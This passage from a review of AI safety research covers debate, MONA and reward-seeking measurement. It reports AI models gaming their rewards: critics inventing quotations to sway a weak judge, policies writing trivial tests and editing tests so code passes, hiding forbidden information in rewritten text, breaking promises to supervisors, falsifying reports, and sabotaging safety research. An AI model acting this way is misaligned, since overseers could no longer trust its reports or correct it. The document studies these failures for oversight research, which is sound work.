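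The team therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. This kept the two sides balanced, but it could stop the critic from explaining an error that needs more than 150 words. The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

Even with the limits, only some critiques identified steps that the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, or declared in capital letters that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. The critic's usual prompt included instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

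Similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026) ended with more exploitation. As Kenton and colleagues describe them, the policy's maths solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade a weaker judge with spurious criticism, and reward hacking got worse. Compared with Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used smaller open models and easier problems, which their policy had largely mastered before training, and they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think a debate will end with the critic exploiting the judge unless something restrains the players. If they are right, the two results are consistent, and debate's success depends heavily on how developers set up the game.

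It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In the preliminary Gemini experiments, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. But in best-of-n experiments that Kenton and colleagues cite, critiques improved accuracy and optimising the critic added little.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

To test how far debate could compensate for a poor judge, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself.

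Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver write a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, whose verdicts were already steady after one critique.

The texts were less reassuring than the accuracy. When the weakened judge saw only one critique, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In its rebuttals, the solver used capital letters and made accusations of its own. But with a rebuttal to read, the judge also returned to examining the mathematics, perhaps because it now had two conflicting accounts to compare.

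Some judges may be too weak for any number of rounds of debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with a single model arguing its case, without training models for either method. Debate worked better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

Another limit is how readily the judge revises its verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to revise its initial verdict.

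Debate training also took longer, because the team quartered the learning rate to keep training stable and only about half of each batch taught the policy to solve problems. Maths also suits debate, because a critic can often point to a definite mistake. An essay or a piece of career advice may contain no such mistake, which makes it harder for a judge to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to test debate on such tasks. They also warn that debate works only if both sides try to win, since two cooperating models could easily fool the judge.

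### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Debate gives the judge more information. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that instead reduces what a policy can gain by fooling a judge over several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come later. A policy can therefore learn to take a step only because it makes a later check easier to pass. MONA removes that credit and trains each step on its own reward alone:

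reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, without seeing what happens next. The overseer can be a person or a model. The policy can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose value the overseer can predict.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but nothing in the reward measured whether they covered the difficult cases. The reward for the code was based on the share of tests it passed. These invented scores show the temptation:

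| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for choosing those tests, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Credit for choosing those tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they raise the later reward. MONA rewards easy and harder tests equally, so it does not push the policy towards easy ones.

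With ordinary training, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the policy earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and did not need anyone to detect the cheating. The team had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment demonstrated the mechanism more than it tested realistic coding.

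The drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to appreciate it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. For that reason, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits developers could still mostly find and fix.

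MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering the user or a coding model writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In another experiment, a policy rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality helped predict the right decision. When the approval came from scoring the decision a frozen model reached after finishing the task, the policy learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues also come from letting another model finish the work, so they wouldn't give MONA's protection on tasks where the final score can be wrong.

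A practical version of MONA would need a learned overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried several in a small grid game. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original team's data, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time after MONA training with an exact overseer. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Too little training may explain the failure, since that run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original.

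### Do models learn to follow the grader?

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from accurate rewards. A policy that does what users want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically wherever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

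In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Planting such hints in a prompt isn't a reliable test, because a capable model may suspect a trap and choose the user's preference for that reason. The team changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

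1. They generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents in which a grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the choice of style followed the grader.

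The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on those preferences. Suppose one copy used a style in 80 percent of its programs when the grader preferred that style, and the other copy used it in 30 percent when the grader preferred the opposite. The gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. It matters that another party disagrees with the grader, because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards and adopt the style to please them.

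The team applied this to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three changed little.

Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

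| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader in both cases. The 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the most striking change is the drop to 9 percent when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave similar results.

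Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The gap's growth during o3's training is better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint, because one set of documents might be more convincing than another, and that bias would affect every checkpoint. The team also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users.

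Still, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The growth was much clearer on some tasks than on others. Fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in ways the team didn't check. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the coding-style documents graded code automatically, so the study doesn't show whether training against a reward model of human preferences has the same effect.

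Reward-seeking would be hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will score highly earns full reward, leaving nothing to penalise. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, describes a related problem in Anthropic's experiments, where models that learned to exploit their rewards also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

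This kind of spread is the main reason Brown-Cohen and Kenton give for wanting more accurate judges, since a policy that is rewarded less often for cheating has less bad behaviour to generalise from. Anthropic had more success with a different remedy. It told the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, so the model was no longer disobeying when it did so. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have since found gaps in it.
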